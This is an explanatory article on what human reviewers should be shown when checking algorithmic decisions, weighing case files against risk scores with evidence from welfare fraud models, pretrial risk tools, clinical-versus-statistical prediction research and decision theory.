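# Case files or risk scores: what human reviewers should see in algorithmic decisions

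## What reviewers are shown and how their judgement is measured

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a person confirms, changes or rejects a statistical model's suggestion before the decision takes effect. Some welfare offices, courts, child protection hotlines, banks and hospitals work this way. The reviewer may see the case records, a score that a model computed from some of those records, a written summary, or several of these at once. Researchers disagree about which display leads to better decisions, and they define "better" differently.

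### One request for money, five ways to show it

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance, and in 2024–25 the department provided 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, a machine learning classifier computes the probability that a request is fraudulent, and the requests with the highest risk go to an employee, who decides whether to pay.

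In an invented example, a man of 58 who has just moved house submits a request. His case file is the underlying evidence: the claim form, identity documents, a tenancy agreement, bank statements and notes of a phone call. A risk score is a number, band or rank that a model computes from part of the recorded data to express how likely an outcome is. His might be 0.83, "high", or 41st among the day's requests. A rank only compares him with the others, so someone would be 41st even on a day without any fraud. A summary is a shorter text that stands in for the file, written by a colleague or a language model. His might read "moved on the 3rd, tenancy agreement unsigned, two bank accounts". An explanation gives the reasons for the score, for instance that a new bank account raised it and a long work record lowered it. If the model does not take tenancy agreements as an input, an explanation of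 its score cannot include the missing signature, however important it is.

DWP gives its officials the case file without the risk score and does not tell them that the model made the referral. It also mixes in requests from a control group, so officials can infer little about a case from having received it.

Other agencies chose differently. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, found that a model in Rotterdam turned 315 inputs on each welfare recipient into a score between 0 and 1. From 2017 to 2021, officials ranked every recipient in the city by that score and referred the highest-scoring tenth for investigation. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch algorithm register, describes a 2023 pilot in which staff got a band (worth investigating or not) and an explanation (the data that had led to that label). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*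 (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers have a score from 1 to 20 alongside the caller's account and the family's records.

The three basic displays are file-only (the case file without a score), score-only (a score without the case file) and file-plus-score (both). DWP shows its officials the file only, Allegheny County uses file-plus-score, and Rotterdam's selection step came close to score-only.

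### What a study can compare

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, uses two functions to show how a model's prediction differs from a reviewing judge's. The model's prediction is f(X), where X is recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). U is contextual information that the judge can see but the model did not use, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. The last term, ε, is noise, meaning anything that sways the judge without predicting much, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue.

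In these terms, showing the score adds f(X) to what the reviewer has. The choice is hard because taking the file away removes both U, which supporters of the evidence want to keep, and much of ε, which supporters of the score want to eliminate.

| Comparison | What the difference measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File-only against file-plus-score | What the score adds for someone who has the evidence | Whether the evidence was needed |
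| Score-only against file-plus-score | What the evidence adds for someone who has the score | Whether the score was needed |
| File-only against score-only | Which of the two serves better by itself | Whether both together beat either |
| File against summary | What a shorter text loses or gains | Anything about scores |

Researchers have rarely compared reviewers who see only the case file with reviewers who see only the risk score, though this would be the most direct test of the question. Much of the evidence cited for either side comes from studies that compare an algorithm's predictions with human ones, where nobody reviews anything. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are right to separate the two kinds of study, because an instrument can predict better than judges do and still fail to improve their decisions when they receive its predictions as advice.

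The word "file" can also mislead. In many laboratory experiments it means a short vignette with the same few facts that the algorithm used, so participants have no information that the algorithm lacked. A judge in a real court has police reports, victim impact statements and clinical assessments in free text. Vignette experiments can measure how people combine a risk score with a few facts, but not how useful a full case file is.

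### Accuracy, errors and the base rate

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that turn out right. It is the most intuitive measure, but a poor one when the base rate (the share of cases in which the outcome occurs) is low. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

Suppose there are 100,000 requests for an advance and 1,000 are fraudulent, a base rate of 1%. An official who pays everyone is 99% accurate but stops no fraud. Suppose a model then flags 600 of the fraudulent requests and, by mistake, 1,980 of the 99,000 honest ones. If reviewers refuse every flagged request, accuracy falls to 97.6%. If they judge every flagged request correctly, it rises to 99.6%. Accuracy therefore differs by only two percentage points between reviewers who rubber-stamp the model's flags and reviewers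 who make no mistakes on them.

Error rates separate these cases better. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the outcome that are wrongly treated as having it, which in the rubber-stamping example is 1,980 out of 99,000, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of cases with the outcome that are missed, here 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. The share of flags that are wrong is a different figure, 1,980 out of 2,580, or about 77%. It is much higher than the false positive rate because honest requests outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1. Reviewers who treat a flag as near-proof of fraud are overlooking this low base rate.

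Nobody knows the base rate for the real advances with any precision. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that its staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests after review over three years. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculates that this is 2,300 a year, equivalent to less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances paid. That figure excludes whatever the model or the officials missed. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 was between zero and £60 million, and the upper figure would be 7.5% of the money advanced. Base rates also differ a great deal between tasks within one department. DWP is trialling another model to select existing Universal Credit claims for review, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab in which 21% of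 such reviews found a payment error.

Both error rates depend on the threshold for "high risk". A lower threshold catches more fraud but wrongly flags more honest people, and statistics alone can't determine whether missing fraud or flagging honest people is worse. To evaluate a score without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly drawn case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly drawn case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. A score is calibrated if its probabilities match actual rates, so that about 10% of people with a 10% risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. Halving every probability in a calibrated score would leave the AUC unchanged but make the probabilities inaccurate, which matters to a reviewer who takes them literally. Few validation studies report calibration,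 according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

### Following the score, and departing from it

An override is a decision that goes against the score or recommendation. Over-reliance is following an algorithm's output when it is wrong. Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen number on a later judgement. For example, an official who would have put the risk at 40% from the file alone might see a score of 0.83 first and settle on 70%. Anchoring on a correct score can improve a judgement, so it is not an error in itself.

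De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two kinds of error that fall under automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool despite available information that it is wrong. Reviewers make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when they act on a wrong recommendation. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, where people ignore a tool after seeing it make a mistake.

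The number of overrides doesn't show how good reviewers' judgement is. Judges in the Dane County court trial followed the recommendation 70% of the time, which could result from excellent judgement or from choosing at random. Researchers need to measure whether reviewers override wrong scores more often than right ones, and this requires scores known to be wrong. Experimenters can insert such scores deliberately. In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so researchers could later compare the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen.

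Even then, an override is not necessarily a failed prediction. A judge who sentences a low-risk offender to prison may be thinking of retribution or deterrence, and a hotline worker may know that colleagues recently investigated the same family. Economists use the term "omitted payoff problem" for decisions that serve aims the outcome measure leaves out.

### Consistency, group gaps, time and reasons

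Consistency means that two reviewers with the same case reach the same decision. Researchers test it by giving several people identical files, or by comparing judges' decisions in courts that assign cases at random, where each judge should receive a similar mix over time. Studies of asylum and immigration judges, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found extreme variation despite random assignment. Consistency alone doesn't show that decisions are sensible, because reviewers may agree only because they all anchor on the same wrong score.

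Gaps between groups also depend on the measure. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, while officials refused payment after referral at almost the same rate in both groups. A flag was therefore equally reliable for either group, which is called predictive parity. Yet if fraud is rare in both groups, the share of honest claimants referred for review must be more than twice as high among non-UK nationals. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot in general achieve both predictive parity and equal error rates, so somebody has to choose between them. The figures by age are harder to defend on any measure. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but officials refused the older group's referred requests only 0.58 times as often.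 DWP accepted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and undertook to retrain it.

Review takes time for both claimants and reviewers. When the model referred a request and an official then approved it, the median delay was one day, whereas requests that no fraud control picked out were paid the same day. A full file takes a reviewer a lot of time. The administrative data behind a single Allegheny County referral include hundreds of elements, and call workers struggle to use them systematically.

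The ability to give reasons is the hardest quality to measure. A claimant who appeals will want to know which facts counted against him. A reviewer shown only a score could cite nothing else, whereas a DWP official who never saw a rating has to find those facts in the file.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Most of these measures require knowing what really happened, but the decision itself often prevents anyone from finding out. This is the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives three examples. A bank observes repayment only if it makes the loan, a court observes whether a defendant returns only if it releases him, and an employer observes performance only after hiring. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) adds child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they chose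 to investigate.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the recorded data. A judge jails 40 and releases 60, of whom 12 miss their court date. Nobody can observe whether the jailed 40 would have missed theirs, so the true rate for all 100 could be anything from 12% (if none of the 40 would have) to 52% (if all of them would have). Assuming that the jailed defendants would have behaved like the released ones gives a rate of 20%, but that assumption fails if the judge jailed them because of something in the file that the data lack. The more reviewers use such contextual information, the harder it is to tell whether they used it well.

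*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such records learns how likely the outcome is among people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. Its users then apply it to everybody. Standard corrections assume that every type of case has some chance of each decision, which is false when experts reliably make the same decision on clear cases.

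Random assignment of cases to judges helps. In a 2018 study of bail that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, lenient and strict judges had comparable caseloads, so Kleinberg and colleagues could use defendants whom only the lenient judges released as stand-ins for those whom the strict judges jailed. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to simulate results under several assumptions. More recently, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still obtains only partial answers when the decision-maker sees more than the algorithm does. Exact answers require the assumption that the decision gives no information about the outcome beyond what is in the recorded data.

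The outcome measure for Universal Credit advances is even more circular. DWP counts a referral as correct when the official refuses payment, so it checks the model against the reviewer's own decision and records a wrongful refusal as a fraud caught. This is a good reason to hide the score, because if officials saw it and anchored on it, their refusals would appear to confirm the model whether or not it was right. DWP also sends officials a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, which lets it estimate how much fraud the model misses. It combines these "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests, and finds the model 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraud as the combined sample. An even mix of the two could not give a ratio above 2 without reweighting, so the phrase presumably means that DWP sampled each group at the same rate.

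### Four positions

Some argue that reviewers should rely mainly on the score and depart from it only in exceptional cases, because a model treats the same recorded facts the same way every time. Others would show reviewers the case file, because it holds contextual information the model lacks and because reviewers cannot check a score without other evidence. A third group would show both in a set order, for instance by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the score. Sceptics argue that no display makes human review reliable, and that public bodies should stop presenting it as the safeguard.

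## The case for relying on the score

Psychologists were arguing for relying on scores decades before any welfare office had a fraud model. They claim that people combine the facts in a case file less accurately than a simple formula does, even when the people are experts and the facts are relevant. They also claim that additional facts often make people more confident without making them more accurate. If they are right, reviewers should accept the score in nearly every case, and showing them the whole file as well will encourage them to override the score, usually wrongly.

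Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish clinical prediction, in which a person considers the data informally, perhaps with colleagues, from mechanical prediction, in which a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the data into a prediction. An admissions committee that discusses its applicants is using the clinical method, since the term is not limited to medicine. Mechanical procedures can be simple. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use in pretrial release decisions, adds up points for nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its designers appear to have taken the points from a regression and rounded them to whole numbers.

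### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He collected about 20 studies in which experts and formulas had predicted the same thing, such as success in training or a return to crime. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts. By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl published *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, there were close to 100 such studies, and the results were much the same.

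*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinical predictions were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In about half the studies, the two methods performed about equally well. Supporters of formulas count those ties in their favour because a formula costs less than an expert's time. That is a fair point about cost, but the ties don't show that the experts predicted badly.

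These totals compare people who have the file with formulas that nobody reviews.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) measures how much formulas and experts differ in accuracy when employers and universities choose people. It combines 25 samples from 17 studies and excludes comparisons in which the formula had information that the expert lacked. In many of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and they knew the jobs and organisations in question. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

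| Outcome predicted | Experts | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grade point average | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The last column concerns how well a formula works on new applicants. A formula fitted to one group picks up some chance patterns, so it does worse on the next group. The strictest estimate comes from applying the formula to new applicants without changing its weights.

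The formula's correlation with job performance is more than 50% higher than the experts', or 43% higher on the strictest estimate. For advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades, the formula and the experts are tied on the strictest estimate. Before any correction for chance patterns, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 individual samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula.

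Neither method predicts very well. The formula's predictions account for about 19% of the variation in job performance, and the experts' predictions account for about 8%. These shares are the squares of the correlations between the predictions and the outcomes.

The selective labels problem also affects these figures. Hiring narrows the range of applicants in a sample, which lowers the correlations. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct for this, and they expect a correction would widen the gap between the formula and the experts. That seems right if hiring narrowed the range of both predictions about equally. But where the experts' own ratings decided who got the job, hiring mainly excluded people they had rated low, so the observed correlations understate the experts' accuracy more than the formula's. In such samples, a correction could narrow the gap.

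### Unstable weights

The usual explanation for the experts' poor predictions is that they weigh facts inconsistently. An interviewer may give past achievements great weight for one candidate and little for the next. To measure this inconsistency, researchers collect many of a person's predictions and use regression to estimate the average weight the person gives each fact, which produces a formula that imitates the person's judgments.

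In 1970, Lewis Goldberg built formulas from the judgements of 29 clinicians who had used the personality test profiles of 861 patients to judge whether each was psychotic or neurotic. The clinicians' judgements correlated with the actual diagnoses at 0.28 on average, and the formulas' at 0.31. The gain is small, but the formulas contained no knowledge beyond the clinicians' own. They did better only because they applied the same weights every time.

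Kuncel and colleagues explain the general case with the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik that splits a person's accuracy into parts. In its standard form:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Here r is the correlation between the person's predictions and the outcomes, and Re is how well the best formula predicts the outcomes from the recorded facts. Rs is how consistently the person applies his own average weights. G is how closely predictions made with those weights match the best formula's. C measures what the person gets right that the formulas miss.

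Suppose the best formula has an accuracy of 0.6, and a reviewer's average weights are ideal (G = 1) but he applies them inconsistently (Rs = 0.7). If his departures from his own weights are pure noise, C is zero and his accuracy is 0.42. He would need a C of about 0.32 to match the formula. Kuncel and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that C is typically zero or very small.

This is probably the best argument for the score, but it is easy to overstate. In a typical lens-model experiment, as in the vignette studies, the judge sees only the facts that the formula uses. A C near zero therefore shows that people rarely find useful patterns in those facts that a simple formula misses, but it doesn't measure the value of contextual information. The hiring and admissions studies are better evidence on that question, because some of the experts had extra information and still did worse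 than the formula.

A common objection to fixed weights is that circumstances change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that they know of no documented case in which a changing job made a selection formula useless. A weighted sum also still works when its weights are somewhat wrong, and a weight would have to switch from positive to negative to do serious damage. If that happened, an expert could set new weights and still do better than by judging each applicant separately. The reply is convincing for jobs. Fraud may be different, because people who commit it have a reason to change their behaviour once they learn what raises the score.

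### Irrelevant detail

Case files also contain material that has no bearing on the outcome, which a reviewer would ideally ignore. In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley had participants make predictions about a person from an informative fact, either alone or with details that participants themselves considered uninformative. The added details made the predictions less extreme, apparently because people averaged them in with the informative fact. An official might, for example, worry less about an unsigned tenancy agreement if the notes of the phone call also recorded where the claimant grew up and which football team he supports.

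Predictions can become less extreme without becoming worse. If irrelevant detail pulled every prediction towards the average by the same proportion, the ranking of cases and the predictions' correlation with outcomes would not change. Predictions that had been too extreme would improve. Dilution makes predictions worse when it weakens the evidence more in some cases than in others. This is likely with real files, since some are much thicker than others.

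The evidence for the effect is also weaker than it once looked. William Waller and Mark Zimbelman reported in 2003 that they had found it in archival data from outside the laboratory. But in 2021, Scott Highhouse and colleagues reported that they had failed to replicate the basic effect in predictions of performance, the kind that employers and universities make.

*Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction*, by Niessen, Kausel and Neumann, tested the related worry that people give stories too much weight. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the hypotheses and analysis were fixed in advance. Participants predicted performance from information in either narrative or numerical form. They considered the narratives more informative and gave them somewhat more weight, as the researchers had expected, but the narratives made them neither less accurate nor more confident.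 This counts against the idea that prose in a file must mislead the reader, although the experiment varied the form of the evidence and did not compare evidence with a risk score.

### Confidence that outgrows accuracy

For *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists, a real man's life history in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, each with five options, and stated how sure they were of each answer. Guessing would have produced 20% correct answers. From the first instalment to the last, accuracy rose from 26% to 28% and confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

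Paul Slovic found much the same with people who had more practice. In the early 1970s he asked eight experienced horse-racing handicappers to predict race results from the five facts they considered most useful, and then from 10, 20 and 40. Their accuracy stayed level while their confidence rose. More information can even lower accuracy. In *The Illusion of Knowledge* (2007), Crystal Hall, Lynn Ariss and Alexander Todorov had people predict basketball games from statistics. Those who also learned the teams' names were more confident but less accurate.

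Oskamp and Slovic compared a thinner file with a thicker one and showed nobody a score. Oskamp also used a single case, and this man's history may not have contained the answers to those 25 questions. A file that does contain the answer should help anyone who reads it. The finding that carries over best to human review is that reviewers can't tell from how certain they feel whether reading more has helped. This matters for overrides because a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to defer to the score.

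### Interviews that worsen predictions

In 1979 the Texas legislature forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had rejected largely because of interviewers' impressions. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2012) report in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* that by the end of medical school and one further year of training, these students did not differ meaningfully from those the school had accepted at first in dropout, grades, clinical performance or honours. Interviewing every applicant had apparently wasted the faculty's time.

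Dana and colleagues suspected that unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like, could do harm. They had 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade point average (GPA) for a particular semester. The researchers gave the interviewers the student's previous GPA and told them it was the best statistical predictor available. Sixty-eight of the interviewers also predicted the GPA of a student they had not met, using only that student's previous GPA and background facts.

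Previous GPA alone correlated with the outcome at 0.65. Predictions made without an interview correlated at 0.61, and those made after an interview at only 0.31. If previous GPA counts as the score, this is close to comparing reviewers who see only the score with reviewers who see both the score and the file, and adding the interview halved the correlation.

For 26 of the interviewers, the researchers made the answers in the second half of the conversation meaningless. The interviewee secretly answered yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words of each question. No interview broke down, and the interviewers felt they had learned as much as those who heard honest answers. Their predictions were also no worse. Another 25 interviewers could ask open questions and always got honest answers, but their predictions were no better.

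In a second study, interviews did not hurt predictions as they had in the first, but they did not help either. After watching recorded interviews with eight other students, 64 students made predictions that correlated with the outcome at 0.28, compared with 0.26 without an interview. Previous GPA was a poorer guide for this group, at 0.37, so interviews had less accuracy to reduce. When Dana and colleagues pooled the two studies, predictions were still significantly better without interviews. But there were only seven semester GPAs to predict in the first study and eight interviewees in the second, so the size of the loss must depend a good deal on whom the researchers recruited.

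The evidence that people misjudge interviews is stronger. Students in the second study learned that half the recordings contained random answers, then guessed which kind they had watched. Of the 32 who had watched a random interview, 19 thought it was honest. In a third study, summarised in the published version of the paper (Dana and colleagues, 2013), participants preferred a random interview to no interview.

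A 20-minute chat is weak evidence, however, and much of a case file is different. A bank statement, for example, can show that one of the model's inputs is false. A finding that small talk distracts people from a good predictor therefore may not apply to bank statements.

### What this means for a reviewer

The comparisons support using a formula to combine facts that have already been established, often by people. Kuncel and colleagues list the predictors for 13 of their 16 workplace samples, and all 13 include interviews or assessment-centre exercises, which are job-like tasks that observers rate. People turned the evidence into ratings before the formula combined them. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that experts are good at collecting information and should leave combining it to a formula.

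A fraud model that runs on administrative records has no such first step, so it never receives details like the unsigned tenancy agreement. The hiring studies therefore support a score based on a careful reading of the file more than one that replaces the reading.

The comparisons are also awkward for score-only review. A reviewer who sees only the score has no other information about the case to improve on it, so he is guessing if he departs from it. His decisions can be as accurate as the formula's, but an office could get that accuracy without employing him. Taken at face value, the comparisons support automating the decision.

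They also don't show that he could tell when the score was wrong. If a clerk had left a digit out of the claimant's income, the resulting score of 0.83 would look just like a correct one. Meehl himself accepted that a rare, decisive fact (a "broken leg") should overrule the formula, but a reviewer has to see some of the evidence to find one.

The argument also depends on how accurate the score is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review in which six pretrial instruments had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. In studies with more than 500 people, sentencing instruments had AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75, and the bottom of that range is little better than chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the comparisons of human and algorithmic predictions in criminal justice as mixed, which is much less favourable to formulas than Meehl's count. More sophisticated models may not change this much. The evidence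 that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods is also mixed, possibly because the usual inputs, such as age and criminal history, are few and simple.

An accurate score is wasted if the person who receives it discounts it. Kuncel and colleagues make this point about job tests that managers ignore when they hire.

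## The case for showing the evidence

A risk score uses only part of the data in the case file. An official with the whole file and the formula could reproduce the score, but nobody could tell from a score of 0.83 that a tenancy agreement was unsigned. Extra information never hurts someone who reasons perfectly, because he can ignore whatever doesn't help. So a reviewer with the file should decide at least as well as one with only the score.

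The main argument for showing the evidence is that a score can't contain more information than the case file. The argument is valid, but it assumes that the reviewer already knows how the facts in the file relate to the outcome. A score combines those facts with weights that the model learned from thousands of earlier cases, and the weights are not in the file. An official can read in the file that a claimant opened a bank account last month, but not how often people with new accounts commit fraud. The argument also fails if the model uses records that the reviewer never receives.

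### What a perfect reasoner can do

The statistician David Blackwell made the argument precise in the early 1950s. One source of information about an unknown outcome is a "garbling" of another if someone who has the other source can produce it by a calculation or by adding random noise, without learning anything more about the outcome. Blackwell proved that a perfect reasoner does at least as well with the original source as with the garbling in every decision, whatever the stakes and the reasoner's prior beliefs. He also proved the converse, that if one source is at least as good as another in every decision, the second must be a garbling of the first.

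The first half has a short proof. A reasoner who has the file can compute the score from it, so he can follow any rule he could have followed with the score alone, such as refusing every claim above 0.8. His best rule for the file therefore can't be worse than his best rule for the score.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, turn the idea into a measure. They define the value of a piece of information V as

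IV(V) = R(V) − R(∅)

where R(V) is the average payoff of a perfect reasoner who sees V, and R(∅) is his average payoff when he knows only the base rate. In their illustration, someone loses 100 points for going without an umbrella in the rain and 50 for carrying one on a dry day. If it rains on 40% of days, he loses 40 points a day on average by never carrying it and 30 by always carrying it, so R(∅) is −30. A perfect forecast would save him all 30 points, and that is its value. In these terms, Blackwell's result is that IV(file) is at least as large as IV(score) for every set of payoffs.

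The perfect reasoner in these definitions knows the base rate and how every fact relates to the outcome. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines value similarly, and adds that people may misread information or give it the wrong weight. IV is therefore an upper limit on how much the file can help a reviewer.

### When the score loses nothing

A risk score is sometimes as informative as the case file behind it. Statisticians call a number a sufficient statistic if, once you know it, you can learn nothing more about the question from the data used to calculate it. If you toss a coin 100 times to estimate how often it lands heads, you need only the number of heads, because the order of the tosses adds no information.

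A correct probability is a sufficient summary of the facts it is based on. If 83% of people with a claimant's age, work record and bank details are committing fraud, a reviewer who knows that figure can't improve on it by looking at those three facts again, and can only do worse, for instance through the dilution effect. Participants in many vignette experiments are in this position, except that real algorithms rarely get the probability exactly right.

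Even when the model is perfect, an office can lose information by turning probabilities into bands. If "high" covers everything from 0.6 to 1, the reviewer can't tell a borderline case from a near-certain one. A more precise number would fix this, but it wouldn't add contextual information that the model never used. If X is the facts the model used and U is the facts it did not, the score can at best equal P(outcome | X). The reviewer wants P(outcome | X, U), which the model can't provide however well it weights X.

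A score is also sufficient only for a particular question. A perfect fraud score is sufficient for predicting fraud, but it may contain no information about whether a family will go hungry if the payment is late. An official who is supposed to consider hardship needs the file for that, even when it can't improve his estimate of fraud.

### The broken leg

Meehl's example of a decisive fact is a broken leg. A formula may be very successful at predicting whether people will go to the cinema in the coming week, but someone who knows that a particular person is laid up with a broken leg will predict better in that case. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, quote the surgeon Atul Gawande's version, which adds that no formula can allow for the infinite range of such events. A designer could add broken legs to the inputs, but few people in the data would have had one, so the model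 could barely estimate the weight. The model would also still be missing other exceptions, such as a funeral or a burst pipe.

The example is persuasive because the fact is easy to check and everyone knows what it implies. Much of a real file is harder to interpret. An official can easily see that a tenancy agreement is unsigned, but he may have little idea how often that indicates fraud.

Broken legs are also rare, which limits how much accuracy reviewers can add by spotting them. Suppose one person in 500 has a broken leg and the formula is right about 80% of the others. Spotting every broken leg would correct at most one prediction in 500. If a reviewer instead thinks he sees a broken leg in ten of the 500, he is wrong about nine. Reversing the formula's predictions for those nine spoils about seven correct ones and fixes about two, so his overrides do more harm than good. Supporters of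 scores can therefore accept Meehl's example and still want overrides to be rare.

### Finding the right cue

Useful facts may be much more common than that among cases a model has flagged. In an invented example, a benefits office has 200 claims with high scores, of which 60 are wrongly paid and 140 are correct. If the office goes by the score alone, it stops all 200. But 50 of the correct claims and 2 of the wrong ones have a letter on file that explains the discrepancy behind the score, perhaps from an employer who reported the same wages twice. Another detail, such as a handwritten form, appears in 40% of both groups and has no bearing on whether a claim is correct.

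| Reviewer's rule | Correct claimants freed | Errors missed | Share of remaining claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every claim | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Clear claims with the letter | 50 | 2 | 39% |
| Clear claims with a handwritten form | 56 | 24 | 30% |
| Clear claims with either | 86 | about 25 | 39% |

(The last row assumes that handwritten forms are equally common with and without the letter.)

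The reviewer who goes by handwriting does no better than picking claims at random. The claims he doesn't clear are no more likely to be wrong than the full set was before his review. But he clears more correct claimants than the reviewer who looks for the letter, so an office that counted only complaints from honest people would rate him higher.

Whether a rule is worth using depends on how bad a missed error is. If missing an error is five times as bad as stopping a correct claim, clearing claims with the letter scores 50 − 2 × 5 = 40 points more than stopping every claim. Clearing handwritten forms loses 64 points. A reviewer who spots the letter but also trusts handwriting scores about 40 points lower than if he had never opened the files.

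Blackwell's theorem guarantees that a perfect reasoner can't do worse by reading the evidence, but an official who has to guess which details matter has no such guarantee. For the perfect reasoner, the letter rule is the best of these rules when a missed error is between roughly 1.6 and 25 times as bad as a wrongly stopped claim. Below that range he would clear everyone, and above it he would stop everyone, whether or not there was a letter. Using the irrelevant cue never beats the better of those two policies.

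### How much context is worth

Iakovlev and Liang ask when it pays to have an evaluator who can take up facts particular to one person. In their model, each person has many yes-or-no characteristics. An algorithm sees a large share of them, the same ones for everybody. A human evaluator sees a smaller share but can learn different ones about each person, as a doctor does who chooses her next question according to the last answer. The value of context is

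v = max U(H) − U(∅)

where U(H) is the person's payoff when the evaluator learns the set of extra facts H, and U(∅) is the payoff when she knows only the standard facts. The maximum is over all sets small enough for her to take in, so v assumes the most helpful conversation possible.

Context can be decisive. Suppose a person's true value is c if his first two characteristics match and −c if they differ. If an evaluator knows only the first, her best estimate is 0, but once she learns the second, she knows the true value. If the true value depends only on the first characteristic, learning the second doesn't help her.

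The main theorem is less favorable to human evaluators. If nobody knows in advance what any of the extra facts means, the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of characteristics grows. Whichever set of facts the evaluator learns, she must average over exponentially many combinations of the characteristics she hasn't seen, so her estimate hardly changes. This effect outweighs the benefit of having exponentially more sets of facts to choose from. With enough characteristics, someone who wants an accurate evaluation should therefore choose the algorithm, which sees more of them. If the human sees 10% of the characteristics and the algorithm 90%, this is already true with 14 characteristics, under a fairly weak condition on the payoffs.

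A risk-averse person should choose a human reviewer, because an evaluator who knows less gives estimates closer to the average. Claimants who prefer a human may therefore be hoping for a less informed decision rather than a more accurate one.

The theorem's main assumption fails for both the broken leg and the explanatory letter, because people know what each implies. Iakovlev and Liang show that context can keep its value when some effects are known in advance. Their example is a patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 and knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. Context can also keep its value when the relevant facts are few enough for a person to disclose them all. They suggest using human evaluation when a few facts contain most of the information, and algorithms when it is spread over a great many. By that test, a human reviewer is much better suited to a benefits file with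 one decisive letter than to a scan whose information is spread across thousands of pixels.

The model compares human evaluators with algorithms but does not include a reviewer who sees both a score and the file. It also assumes that both evaluators reason perfectly, which excludes the official who trusts handwriting.

### Information that people leave unused

Guo and colleagues measure how much one source of information could add to decisions people have made. If D is those decisions and V is the information from that source, the added value is R(D ∪ V) − R(D), which is how much a perfect reasoner who knows D gains by also seeing V. A low figure means either that V is useless or that people have already used it.

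They applied the measure to chest X-rays, with blood test results as the outcome. Each of five image models added information to the radiologists' written reports. The reports also added information to each model, even though the models had worked from the same kind of images. This supports keeping a person's reading of the evidence, although nobody in this comparison reviewed a score.

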